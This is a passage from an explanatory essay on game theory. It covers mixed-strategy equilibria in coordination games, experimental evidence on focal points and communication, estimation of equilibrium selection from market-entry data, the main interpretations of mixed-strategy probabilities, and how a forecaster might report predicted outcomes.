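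The mixed equilibrium also changes in an implausible direction when the payoffs change. If a hare becomes worth 3.5, each hunter must hunt stag with probability 7/8 to keep the other indifferent, so making hare more attractive increases stag hunting in the mixed equilibrium. These are good reasons not to predict the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game among experienced players. They don't apply to a game like matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium for players to move towards.

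Learning favours hare, the risk-dominant of the two pure equilibria. A population moves towards stag only if more than 3/4 of it hunts stag at the start. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) added occasional mistakes to learning models of this kind. About 3/4 of the population must make mistakes at once to move it from hare to stag, but only about 1/4 to move it from stag to hare. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time at hare, although reaching hare from stag may take far longer than any real group plays. None of these models covers the first meeting of two strangers, who have no earlier play to learn from.

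### Focal points

Strangers can still coordinate if one option stands out to both of them. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to try to match a partner they could not talk to by choosing heads or tails, and 36 of 42 chose heads. The payoffs gave no reason to prefer heads, and a payoff matrix doesn't show that people usually say "heads" before "tails".

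Schelling then made the prizes unequal, which turned the question into a battle of the sexes without communication. If both chose heads, person A got $3 and person B got $2. If both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. Of the 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though B's larger prize was on tails. Pairing these people at random would produce a match 58 percent of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the side with their own larger prize with probability 3/5, so they match 48 percent of the time.

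Schelling's respondents were an informal sample, and later evidence was less favorable to focal points. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between options labelled X and Y. When each player got $5 for matching on either option, about 64 percent of pairs would have matched. When one player got $5 and the other $5.10, and the option they matched on determined who got more, the rate fell to about 38 percent. People apparently stopped relying on the label and started reasoning about who would give way.

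### Coordination with and without messages

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had subjects play the game repeatedly against changing anonymous partners. When a pair coordinated, one player earned 600 points and the other 200, and points determined each player's chance of winning a cash prize. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their favourite with probability 3/4, so pairs fail to coordinate 62.5 percent of the time. Without communication, subjects failed to coordinate in roughly 60 percent of games.

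The mixed equilibrium thus came close to the overall rate, despite the learning argument against it. This may be because the players changed partners and so had no shared history from which to work out whose turn it was. When one player could send a message first, about 95 percent of pairs matched. Letting both send messages at the same time helped much less, because both could announce their own favourite.

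*Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) tested a stag hunt in which the safe action always earned 800 points, and the risky one earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, both players chose the safe action in 160 of 165 games in the later rounds, and no pair reached the equilibrium that was better for both. When both players could send messages, about 90 percent of pairs reached it. Risk dominance would have correctly predicted play only when there were no messages, even though the payoffs were the same in both cases.

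### Mixing is different from not knowing the equilibrium

A forecaster who thinks that two people will coordinate, but doesn't know on which concert, should not report the mixed equilibrium. Here are three forecasts for Bach or Stravinsky, with the row player's choice first. The last one gives each pure equilibrium a weight of 40 percent and the mixed one 20 percent:

| Outcome | Mixed equilibrium | Even chance of each pure equilibrium | Weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent |
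|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, Bach | 2/9 | 1/2 | 0.444 |
| Bach, Stravinsky | 4/9 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Stravinsky, Bach | 1/9 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Stravinsky, Stravinsky | 2/9 | 1/2 | 0.444 |

Two players who randomize independently cannot reach each pure equilibrium with probability 1/2. If the row player chooses Bach with probability p and the column player chooses Bach with probability q, they choose different concerts with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, and then the players reach the same pure equilibrium every time. The same argument applies to any other positive weights on the two pure equilibria.

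Wolpert points out in *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* that averaging over several strategy pairs usually gives a forecast in which the players' actions are correlated, even if the players choose independently within each pair. In the forecast that weights the equilibria 40, 40 and 20 percent, the row player chooses Bach with probability 0.53 and the column player with probability 0.47. Treating these choices as independent would give about a 50 percent chance of a match, but the chance under the forecast is 89 percent.

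The forecasts also differ in how they should change after an observation. Suppose the pair plays the same equilibrium on two evenings, and both go to Bach on the first. The forecaster with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent should then give the Bach equilibrium a probability of 0.4/0.444 = 90 percent and the mixed one 10 percent. A forecaster who was certain of the mixed equilibrium should make the same forecast for the second evening as for the first.

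Correlation can also come from the players themselves, as when the concert-goers follow a coin toss they can both see. Each then expects a payoff of 3/2, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive signals that may be related and each one's response to their signal is optimal. (Correlated quantal response equilibrium extends the idea to players who make mistakes.)

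Private signals can do more than a public coin. Osborne and Rubinstein give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are (bottom, left) and (top, right), and the mixed one gives each player 4⅔. Suppose a device picks (top, left), (top, right) or (bottom, left) with probability 1/3 each and shows each player only their own action. If the row player is told to play top, left and right are equally likely, so top earns 4 on average and bottom earns 3.5. If the row player is told to play bottom, the column player will play left, so bottom is the best response. The same reasoning applies to the column player. Each player earns 5 on average, and no weighted average of the three Nash equilibria gives both players that much. Correlated choices therefore don't prove that people are switching between Nash equilibria.

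### What data on market entry can identify

Economists face the selection problem when they try to infer firms' profits from their decisions. In the standard example, two firms choose at the same time whether to enter a market that is profitable for one firm but not for two:

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | −1, −2 | 2, 0 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

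Either firm entering alone is an equilibrium. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) gives a short formula for the mixed equilibrium. Each firm enters with a probability equal to the other firm's profit from entering alone, divided by how much that profit falls when the other firm has a competitor. Firm 1 therefore enters with probability 1/3 and firm 2 with probability 2/3, even though firm 1 has more to gain from the market.

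If we know these payoffs and observe many such markets, we can estimate how often each equilibrium occurs. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of the equilibria in which firm 1 or firm 2 enters alone, and let sₘ be the probability of the mixed equilibrium. Then

- both firms enter with probability (2/9)sₘ, and neither enters with probability (2/9)sₘ;
- only firm 1 enters with probability s₁ + (1/9)sₘ;
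- only firm 2 enters with probability s₂ + (4/9)sₘ.

Suppose both firms enter in 4 percent of markets, neither enters in 4 percent, only firm 1 enters in 50 percent and only firm 2 in 42 percent. Then sₘ = 0.18, s₁ = 0.48 and s₂ = 0.34. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) derives equations of this form for any two-by-two game with three equilibria. The data contain three independent frequencies and the selection rule has two unknowns, so one equation is left over as a check. In this example, the check is that markets with two entrants must be as common as markets with none. If they aren't, we have the wrong payoffs or the firms are not playing Nash equilibria.

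Usually the payoffs are unknown, which makes the problem harder. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) uses a simple model in which firm 1 earns ε₁ if it enters alone and ε₁ − θ₁ if both firms enter, and firm 2 likewise earns ε₂ or ε₂ − θ₂. The firms know all these numbers, but the economist sees only who enters and wants to estimate θ₁ and θ₂, the amounts each firm loses when its competitor also enters. Suppose ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the firms play only pure equilibria. If ε₁ is below θ₁ and ε₂ is below θ₂, either firm could be the sole entrant.

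Now suppose both firms enter in 25 percent of markets, only firm 1 in 45 percent and only firm 2 in 30 percent. Each row of this table fits the data perfectly:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Share of markets with two pure equilibria | How often firm 1 is the entrant there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 19% | never |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 25% | always |

The values in between along the curve (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) = 0.25 also fit the data. Firm 1 is the sole entrant more often than firm 2. This could be because competition hurts firm 1 less, or because firm 2 stays out whenever either firm could be the sole entrant. We cannot determine which from entry data alone, however much we collect.

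### Counting firms, bounding payoffs or estimating the rule

One solution is to predict only what the equilibria have in common. In the model above, when a market has two pure equilibria, exactly one firm enters in each, so the number of entrants doesn't depend on the selection rule. In *Entry in Monopoly Market*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) studied car dealers in isolated markets and estimated how large a market must be to support one dealer or two. They concluded that an existing dealer does not block a second one from entering. Their approach does not predict which firm enters, and it fails if firms play the mixed equilibrium, because then both firms or neither may enter.

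Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, showed that the payoffs can be estimated without a selection rule. A model with several equilibria is incomplete because it doesn't give every outcome a single probability, but it still limits how often each outcome can occur. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5, entry by firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium in 25 percent of markets and one of several in another 25 percent, so it should occur in 25 to 50 percent of markets. An observed share of 45 percent is consistent with these values, while 60 percent would rule them out. Ciliberto and Tamer (2003), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, applied this approach to US airlines' decisions about which markets to serve.

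With many parameters, the bounds are slow to compute. Koh (2022), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, uses only the upper bounds, which require that an outcome occur no more often than it is an equilibrium. For Walmart's and Kmart's entry decisions, this gave ranges for nine parameters in under two minutes, while approximating the full set of restrictions took 3.9 hours of computing time. However, using only the upper bounds gives wider ranges. In the example above, they would allow θ₁ = 0.30 with θ₂ = 0.45, although both firms would then enter in 38.5 percent of markets, compared with 25 percent in the data.

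Bounds on payoffs don't tell a forecaster what will happen in a new market where either firm could enter. Bajari and colleagues therefore estimate the selection rule together with the payoffs. They draw many possible sets of payoffs, compute all the equilibria of each with Gambit, and give each equilibrium e the probability

exp(β·y(e)) / Σ exp(β·y(e′)),

where the sum runs over all the game's equilibria, y(e) lists features such as whether e is pure, and β gives each feature a weight. Computing every equilibrium took up to 20 minutes for a game with five players and two actions each, so they compute each game's equilibria once and reweight the games as the payoff estimates change.

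To identify both the firms' profits and the rule that selects an equilibrium, researchers need a variable that directly affects one firm's profits but not its rivals', such as its distance from the site. A distant enough rival will almost certainly stay out, so the other firm's choice reveals its own profits without strategic complications. The game must also have few enough equilibria. Two players with four actions each produce 15 independent outcome frequencies and, if the game is nondegenerate, at most 15 equilibria, which is manageable. With five actions each, there are 24 frequencies and up to 31 equilibria, so an unrestricted selection rule may be impossible to recover.

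Estimating how often firms mix also takes a lot of data. Bajari and colleagues simulated a two-firm entry game in which the mixed equilibrium had a weight of 1, or a 58 percent probability when there are also two pure equilibria. With 25 markets, the estimates of this weight varied widely and averaged −1.74, which would imply 8 percent. With 400 markets, they averaged 0.73, or 51 percent. The estimated cost of competition was accurate even in the smallest samples. The frequency of mixing is harder to estimate because a market with one entrant looks the same whether or not the firms mixed, so only markets with two entrants or none reveal mixing.

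They then applied the method to 414 highway paving contracts that California awarded in 1999 and 2000, treating the four largest contractors' decisions to bid as an entry game. Equilibria that maximized the firms' joint profits were far more likely to be played (a weight of 6.4), and equilibria that were worse for every firm than some other equilibrium were far less likely (−5.4). Pure equilibria had a weight of −1.35, which makes a mixed equilibrium about four times as likely as a pure one that is otherwise the same. But the 95 percent interval for this weight runs from −2.49 to 0.20, so pure equilibria could instead be slightly more likely.

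The pure equilibrium with the highest "Nash product" got an additional 4.4, which more than cancels the penalty for being pure. Bajari and colleagues included this feature to represent risk dominance. However, their 2007 version describes it as the product of the players' utilities, whereas Harsanyi and Selten multiply the losses from deviating. The two products can rank equilibria differently. In the stag hunt, the product of payoffs is higher for stag (16 to 9), but the product of losses is higher for hare (9 to 1).

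The estimated weights also depend on the profit model being right. The model implies that preparing a bid cost one of the firms about $160,000, or 5 percent of the average winning bid, while an industry guide puts the usual cost at about 1 percent. The four contractors met repeatedly at auctions, which gave them the opportunity and the incentive to settle on equilibria that were good for them as a group. Two strangers choosing a concert for the first time have no such history, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the contractors' selection rule to apply to them.

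## What the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium mean

In the mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky, the row player chooses Bach with probability 2/3. Against the column player's mix, both concerts give the row player the same average payoff, so choosing Bach every time, or half the time, would be just as good. But if the row player chose Bach only half the time, the column player would do better to choose Stravinsky every time. The equilibrium therefore requires the row player to choose Bach with probability exactly 2/3, even though the row player gains nothing by choosing that probability over any other.

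Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, write that students easily come to suspect that mixed strategies are a mathematical trick game theorists use to ensure that every game has an equilibrium. They also point out that the difficulty arises whenever an equilibrium leaves a player with several best responses, with or without mixing.

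Nash gave one argument for the exact probabilities in his doctoral thesis, which *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes at length. If rational players can predict their own behavior, knowing the prediction should not lead them to act against it. A forecast that the row player will choose Bach with probability 1/2 fails this test, because the column player would respond with Stravinsky and the row player would then want to choose Stravinsky too. A forecast that the row player will choose Bach with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3 passes, since neither has a reason to depart from it, though neither has a reason to comply with it either. The argument also depends on there being only one solution, and the concert game has three equilibria.

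So it isn't obvious what the 2/3 describes. Game theorists have interpreted it as the bias of a coin that one person tosses, the share of a population that goes to Bach, the chance that a person has a hidden reason to prefer Bach, or the other player's belief about how likely that person is to go to Bach.

### A coin tossed on purpose

In their 1944 book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern interpreted the probabilities as actual randomization. They argued that choosing a side at random protects a player of matching pennies, because the opponent cannot discover an intention that the player doesn't have.

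This defence works well in zero-sum games. In the small game from von Stengel's slides, the row player guarantees an average of 2/5 by choosing top with probability 4/5. If the column player learns and responds to the row player's probability, but doesn't see the resulting choice, the row player earns less with any probability other than 4/5 and so is no longer indifferent.

Concealment can't be the row player's reason for choosing Bach with probability 2/3 in the concert game, because the row player would like the column player to find out. If the column player knows that the row player will certainly go to Bach, the column player goes too, and the row player gets 2.

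Osborne and Rubinstein make a broader criticism. They accept that people sometimes randomize: poker players bluff at random, governments audit taxpayers at random, and some shops offer random discounts. But people usually do this to influence others, and a mixed equilibrium leaves that motive out. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is not indifferent between audit rates. Here is a simple audit game, with the authority as the row player:

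| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | 3, 0 | 3, −4 |
| **Don't audit** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

In equilibrium, the authority audits with probability 1/5, the taxpayer cheats with probability 1/4, and the authority's expected payoff is 3 whether or not it audits. If the authority instead announces an audit rate of 25 percent and sticks to it, the taxpayer complies and the authority earns 3.75, whereas at 15 percent the taxpayer cheats and the authority earns 0.45. A real authority cares a great deal about this difference, but in the equilibrium its choice of audit rate doesn't affect its payoff, because the taxpayer can't observe the rate and respond to it.

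Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt that children playing matching pennies with their fingers choose at random. A child is more often guessing what the other will do, or trying to mislead them. Hendon and colleagues note another problem, which is that an awkward mixture takes some effort to carry out. Because the mixture earns no more than a single action, even a little extra effort makes the single action better.

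Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that a person who maximizes expected utility may toss a coin between equally good options but never has to. He discusses a traveller who must choose between Aleppo and Damascus while an oracle predicts the choice and sends Death to the same city. If the oracle can't foresee a coin toss, tossing one raises the chance of survival from zero to 1/2. The coin helps only because the oracle can't predict it, so going to Aleppo for certain would be at least as good if the oracle couldn't predict that either.

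Some other theories of choice make randomizing strictly better. Suppose a player of matching pennies has no idea what the opponent will do and judges each option by its worst expected payoff. That is −1 for heads or tails but 0 for tossing a fair coin, so the player prefers to toss the coin. Once the coin lands on heads, however, playing heads still has a worst expected payoff of −1, so the player would rather toss again. Zollman finds this kind of regret in several of the theories that favour randomizing.

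If a player chooses by flipping a weighted coin, the probability of 2/3 describes that one person's behavior. Over many evenings, that person should go to Bach about two-thirds of the time, with no pattern that the other player could exploit. Someone who always went to Bach, or who alternated between the concerts, would be evidence against this interpretation, and researchers have looked for such patterns in laboratories and in sport. A forecaster who draws an outcome from the distribution would be imitating what the players do, but the forecaster's draw needn't match the players' actual choices.

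### Shares of a population

The 2/3 can also describe how often an action is chosen across a population, in which case nobody has to toss a coin. Nash proposed this interpretation too in his thesis, under the name "mass action", but left it out of his publications. Each position in the game has its own large population, and one person is drawn at random from each to play. The players don't need to understand the game or be good at reasoning, only to notice how well each action has been doing.

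Suppose the share of people taking each action has stopped changing, and people use only the actions that do best. Then every action in use is a best response to the shares in the other population, so the shares form an equilibrium. Because people in different positions don't collaborate, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their shares.

Osborne's textbook bases its account of mixed equilibrium on steady states of this kind. In matching pennies, half of each population could always show heads and the other half always tails. Anyone drawn to play would then face heads with probability 1/2, as if every opponent tossed a coin. To tell these cases apart, we have to observe each person more than once. If we observed 300 row players in the concert game on ten evenings each, and 200 always chose Bach while 100 always chose Stravinsky, the data would fit the population interpretation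 perfectly, although none of the players randomized.

Biologists have little trouble with this interpretation, since animals inherit much of their behavior. Sethi, in *Mixed Strategy*, gives the standard example, in which two animals contest a resource and each is either aggressive (a hawk) or not (a dove):

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Dove** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each animal is a hawk with probability 2/3. If 60 percent of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 1.6 on average and a dove 1.4, so hawks become more common. At 70 percent, a hawk earns 1.2 and a dove 1.3, so hawks become less common. The share of hawks settles at 2/3 from any starting point that includes both types.

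Separate populations of row and column players, by contrast, move away from the mixed equilibrium of the concert game. Sethi's example differs because the animals are all matched within one population and can't base their behavior on a role. If territory owners and intruders evolved separately, one group would normally end up as hawks and the other as doves. A forecaster who relies on population shares therefore needs to know whether people can tell which role they have.

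Osborne and Rubinstein object that this interpretation requires an account of the forces that prevent other steady states. Weibull gives part of that account in his contribution to Kuhn and colleagues. If people tend to switch to actions that do better than average, including actions that nobody currently uses, the shares of people taking each action can stay constant only at a Nash equilibrium. If people only copy others, a population can stay at a state that isn't a Nash equilibrium, because when everyone takes the same action there is no other action to copy. Even with copying, any state that is stable under small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium.

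These results describe where the shares can settle, but the shares may never settle. In matching pennies, under the copying process that biologists commonly use, the shares circle the even split without getting closer to it.

Some games also have no population to draw players from, as Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* points out. Two governments in a crisis, unlike drivers who meet at a junction, do not come from a large pool, so the 2/3 could not be the share of a population that chooses an action.

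When the probabilities describe shares of a population, data can contradict the equilibrium in two ways. The observed shares may differ from the predicted ones, or the actions in use may earn different average payoffs, which people should have noticed. Drawing an outcome from the equilibrium distribution is like picking one person at random from each population. Once the forecaster knows which two people will play, their past choices are a better guide than the population shares.

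### Reasons that other people cannot see

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, showed how a mixed equilibrium can describe two particular players who don't deliberately randomize. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly, and only that player knows by how much. For example, a player's mood might make one of the concerts a little more appealing tonight. Each player then has a definite best action, but nobody else can predict it. This idea is called purification because it turns a mixed equilibrium into one in pure strategies, and Morris (2008) surveys it in *Purification*.

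We can work this out for matching pennies, where the row player wins when the coins match. Each player gets a private bonus for showing heads, drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and ε. The row player shows heads with probability P, and the column player with probability Q.

If the row player's bonus is s, heads earns 2Q − 1 + s and tails earns 1 − 2Q, so the row player shows heads when s is greater than 2 − 4Q. If the column player's bonus is t, heads earns 1 − 2P + t and tails earns 2P − 1, so the column player shows heads when t is greater than 4P − 2. Because the bonuses are uniform,

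P = 1 − (2 − 4Q)/ε and Q = 1 − (4P − 2)/ε.

Solving these two equations gives, for ε up to 4,

P = 1/2 + ε(4 + ε) / [2(16 + ε²)],

Q = 1/2 − ε(4 − ε) / [2(16 + ε²)].

| Largest bonus, ε | Row player shows heads if the bonus exceeds | P | Column player shows heads if the bonus exceeds | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.513 | 0.051 | 0.488 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.005 | 0.499 |

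As ε shrinks to zero, both probabilities approach 1/2, the mixed equilibrium of the original game. But at every positive ε, a player is indifferent only if the bonus equals the cutoff, which has probability zero. The limit hardly depends on how the bonuses are distributed. If they were uniform between −ε and ε, so that they favoured tails as often as heads, both probabilities would be exactly 1/2 for any ε.

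The concert game works the same way. Suppose each person gets a private bonus, again uniform between 0 and ε, if they both go to that person's favourite concert. There is an equilibrium in which each chooses their favourite when the bonus exceeds a cutoff c, where c(c + 3) = ε. The chance that the bonus exceeds c is (2 + c)/(3 + c), which is 0.697 for ε = 1 and 0.670 for ε = 0.1. As ε shrinks, it approaches 2/3, the probability of choosing the favourite in the mixed equilibrium.

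Harsanyi proved that this is possible for all the equilibria of almost all games, with small independent shocks to the payoffs. The theorem doesn't help with equilibrium selection, though. Even with the bonuses, always meeting at Bach and always meeting at Stravinsky are both equilibria of the concert game.

Osborne and Rubinstein raise three objections to a related idea, in which a player's choice depends on private information that has no effect on payoffs. One is that it is hard to believe people base deliberate choices on irrelevant things. Harsanyi's shocks avoid this objection because they affect payoffs, but they give players very little incentive to choose the better action. With ε = 0.1, a player of matching pennies gains at most about 0.05 by choosing the better side, and this gain shrinks with ε.

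They also call the predicted behavior fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what the manager eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often the manager takes each action, and other people's beliefs would then have to change too. In Harsanyi's model, the cutoffs adjust to a new distribution of shocks and the probabilities stay close to the equilibrium, but this assumes the players know the new distribution.

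The most important objection for a forecaster is that someone has to identify the hidden factor, and Osborne and Rubinstein complain that people who apply mixed equilibria rarely do. *Purification* (Lubensky 2014) identifies one for price competition. Two firms set prices for loyal customers, who visit only one store, and shoppers, who buy wherever the price is lower. When costs are known, both firms choose prices at random in the only equilibrium. If each firm's cost instead varies a little and only that firm knows it, each cost leads to one definite price, and the distribution of prices approaches the original mixture as the variation shrinks. With access to the firms' accounts, we could test this explanation by checking whether prices follow costs.

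Hendon and colleagues suggest that the hidden factor is instead how long each player has been thinking. Both players start from the same rough theory of what each will do. They find the best responses to it, average these into the theory and repeat, giving each new response less weight. Each player has to act at some random moment, and then plays the best response to the current theory.

Suppose the starting theory in matching pennies is that the row player shows heads with probability 0.9 and the column player shows heads with probability 0.6. The row player's best response is heads in the first round of thinking, tails in the next five, and then heads again for a while. Over many rounds, heads and tails are each the best response about half the time. An observer who doesn't know when the row player will stop thinking should therefore forecast heads with probability 1/2, even though the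 row player never randomizes.

This process settles at an equilibrium in every two-by-two game, but not in every larger game. Hendon and colleagues admit that a shared starting theory is a serious assumption. The players must also stop at unrelated times, because two people who always stopped in the same round would never meet. If both start with the same theory of how often people choose their favourite concert, their best responses change together, so in every round the best response is "favourite" for both or "other" for both.

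When the probabilities come from hidden information, such as a player's mood or costs, the players' choices are not random. Drawing an outcome at random simulates how those moods or costs arise before the game. A forecaster who could observe them would predict the choices exactly and would not need a draw.

### The chance of being found out

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea that players randomize deliberately with Harsanyi's idea that they have private information. In their model, each player's private information is the probability they assign to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, any regular equilibrium of a two-player game is close to an equilibrium of their model in which almost every player strictly prefers their strategy to any other.

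In matching pennies, even a small chance of being found out gives a player a reason to toss a coin. Suppose the row player thinks there is a small chance t that the column player will learn the row player's probability of heads, p, and respond to it. If the column player does not learn p, they show heads half the time and the row player expects 0. If they do learn it, the row player expects −|2p − 1|. Overall, the row player expects −t|2p − 1|, so for any t above zero the only best choice is p = 1/2. If tossing the coin has a cost, it is still worthwhile as long as t is greater than the cost. In a one-dollar game, a 1 percent chance of being found out justifies spending up to one cent on the toss.

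In the concert game, the same suspicion doesn't lead to any coin tosses. A row player who expects to be found out wants to commit to Bach, because the column player will then follow. If a column player who has found out nothing chooses Bach slightly less than 1/3 of the time, row players with t above a cutoff choose Bach and those with t below it choose Stravinsky. The row player's 2/3 probability of choosing Bach is then the probability that their t is above the cutoff, as in Harsanyi's model.

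Reny and Robson interpret an equilibrium mixture as partly deliberate randomization and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player is using. The balance between the two depends on the game. They show that players randomize when the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies. Their model makes deliberate randomization more plausible in games of conflict, but the model would be hard to test because it depends on private suspicions that nobody records.

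### An opinion about the other player

On the remaining interpretation, 2/3 is the probability that the column player assigns to the row player going to Bach, not a description of the row player's behavior. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) assume that each player chooses a definite action and that the other may not know which. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the other player's actions. A player is rational if their action maximizes their expected payoff given their conjecture, and a player knows something if they give it probability 1.

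Their theorem for two players is as follows. Suppose that both players know

- the game, meaning both payoff matrices;
- that both of them are rational;
- both players' conjectures.

Then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium in which each player's mixed strategy is the other player's conjecture about what that player will do.

The proof starts with any row that the column player thinks possible. Because the column player knows that the row player is rational, and knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture, that row must be a best response to the row player's conjecture. Otherwise the column player would have given it probability zero. The same is true of every column that the row player thinks possible. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, so by the best-response condition the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

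Many game theorists had assumed that equilibrium requires common knowledge, in which both players know something, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. With two players, one level is enough. (With three or more, the theorem needs common knowledge of the conjectures, and the players' probabilities may differ only because of their information.)

Assuming that the players know each other's conjectures is still demanding. Suppose the row player is sure that the column player will go to Bach, and the column player is sure that the row player will go to Stravinsky. Each goes to their own favourite, and they miss each other. Both are rational, and both may know the payoffs and know that the other is rational. Their conjectures are not an equilibrium, and the only missing condition is that each knows what the other expects.

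Aumann and Brandenburger describe one way a player could know another's conjecture. A car salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and a customer who knows those statistics knows what he expects of her. They add that they "don't want to make too much of" this story. They also stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because people can reach an equilibrium by accident without knowing much.

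*Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of such results, concludes that they are an unsatisfactory justification for Nash equilibrium. One of its concerns is the assumption that players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. The two-player theorem doesn't use this assumption, but anyone who applies the theorem to two strangers still has to explain how they came to know each other's opinions.

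Suppose the conditions hold in the concert game, with conjectures of 2/3 and 1/3. Each player expects the same payoff from either concert and may go to either. All four outcomes are consistent with the equilibrium, and it gives no reason to expect any one of them more often than another. If a thousand pairs of people held these conjectures and every row player went to Stravinsky, the column players would have been wrong. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't require conjectures to be accurate.

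A player may even choose an action that has probability zero in the equilibrium. In the three-by-three game from Osborne's textbook, the row player is certain that the column player won't choose the left column. Yet left gives the column player the same expected payoff as the other two columns, so choosing it would be rational. (This can't happen in a nondegenerate game.) Osborne and Rubinstein therefore call the predictive content of an equilibrium weak when its probabilities are beliefs.

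That may not trouble Rubinstein, whose *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) treats game theory as a study of the concepts people use in reasoning about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behavior. Forecasters do try to predict behavior, so they can't dismiss the problem for the same reason. In Rubinstein's view, an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan together with the considerations that make it optimal, which can include what other people expect the player to do.

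The outcome distribution is also odd here, because it doesn't match either player's beliefs. It gives probability 4/9 to both players going to their own favourites. But the row player knows their own choice, so they think this outcome has probability 2/3 if they have chosen Bach and zero if they haven't. The column player is in the same position. Drawing an outcome from the distribution therefore doesn't simulate anything that happens in the game or anything either player believes.

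We would have to ask two people what they expect to find out whether they are in this kind of equilibrium, because their choices alone don't show it. If the row player says that the column player is equally likely to go to either concert, the pair's beliefs are not the mixed equilibrium, whatever they do. If the answers are 2/3 and 1/3, a forecaster still needs a reason to think these opinions are accurate before using them to predict a choice. The car salesman has such a reason, because his opinion comes from records of what customers did.

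## Reporting the distribution, the likeliest outcome or a random draw

A forecaster who has settled on a mixed equilibrium still has to decide what to publish. It could be the whole outcome distribution, the single likeliest outcome, or a draw, meaning one outcome picked at random with the equilibrium probabilities. The last of the three worked two-by-two games is a convenient test case because it has only one equilibrium. The row player's mix is (1/5, 4/5) and the column player's is (2/3, 1/3), so the outcome distribution is

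| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| **Bottom** | 8/15 | 4/15 |

### How often each guess is right

Suppose first that the players really do choose with these probabilities. A forecaster who names bottom-left is right with probability 8/15, or 53 percent. A forecaster who draws is right only when the draw and the outcome happen to agree. Both are top-left with probability (2/15)², both are top-right with probability (1/15)², and so on, so the chance of a hit is

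(4 + 1 + 64 + 16)/225 = 85/225, or 38 percent.

In any game, naming an outcome drawn at random can't achieve a higher expected hit rate than always naming the likeliest one. Let rₖ be the true probability of outcome k, and suppose the forecaster names outcome k with probability gₖ, independently of how the play turns out. The expected hit rate is Σ gₖrₖ, a weighted average of the rₖ, so it can't exceed the largest rₖ, which is the hit rate from always naming the likeliest outcome. The two rates are equal only if every outcome the forecaster might draw is tied for likeliest, as in matching pennies, where all four outcomes have probability 1/4.

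Now suppose the equilibrium is wrong. Write p for the predicted distribution, r for the true one and m for the outcome that p makes likeliest. Naming m succeeds with probability rₘ, and a draw from p succeeds with probability Σ pₖrₖ. Here are the results for three ways the players might really behave:

| True probabilities of top and left | Naming bottom-left | Draw from the equilibrium | Best fixed guess |
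|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 and 2/3 (the equilibrium) | 53% | 38% | 53% |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 33% | 28% | 33% |
| 1/2 and 1/3 | 17% | 22% | 33% |

In the last row, the draw beats naming bottom-left because bottom-left is one of the two least likely outcomes there, but naming top-right or bottom-right would do better still. Someone who doubts the equilibrium should therefore change the probabilities rather than draw from them. For example, if the forecaster thinks the first and last rows are equally plausible, bottom-left has an overall probability of 35 percent and is still the best guess, while a draw from the equilibrium would be right 30 percent of the time.

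Naming the most likely outcome is sure to be the best single guess only when all mistakes carry the same penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for failing to predict top-right when it occurs and 1 for any other mistake. Naming bottom-left then has an expected penalty of 16/15, and naming top-right has an expected penalty of 14/15, so the best single guess is the least likely outcome. Readers need the full distribution, not just the most likely outcome, to do this calculation with their own penalties.

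### Scoring the whole distribution

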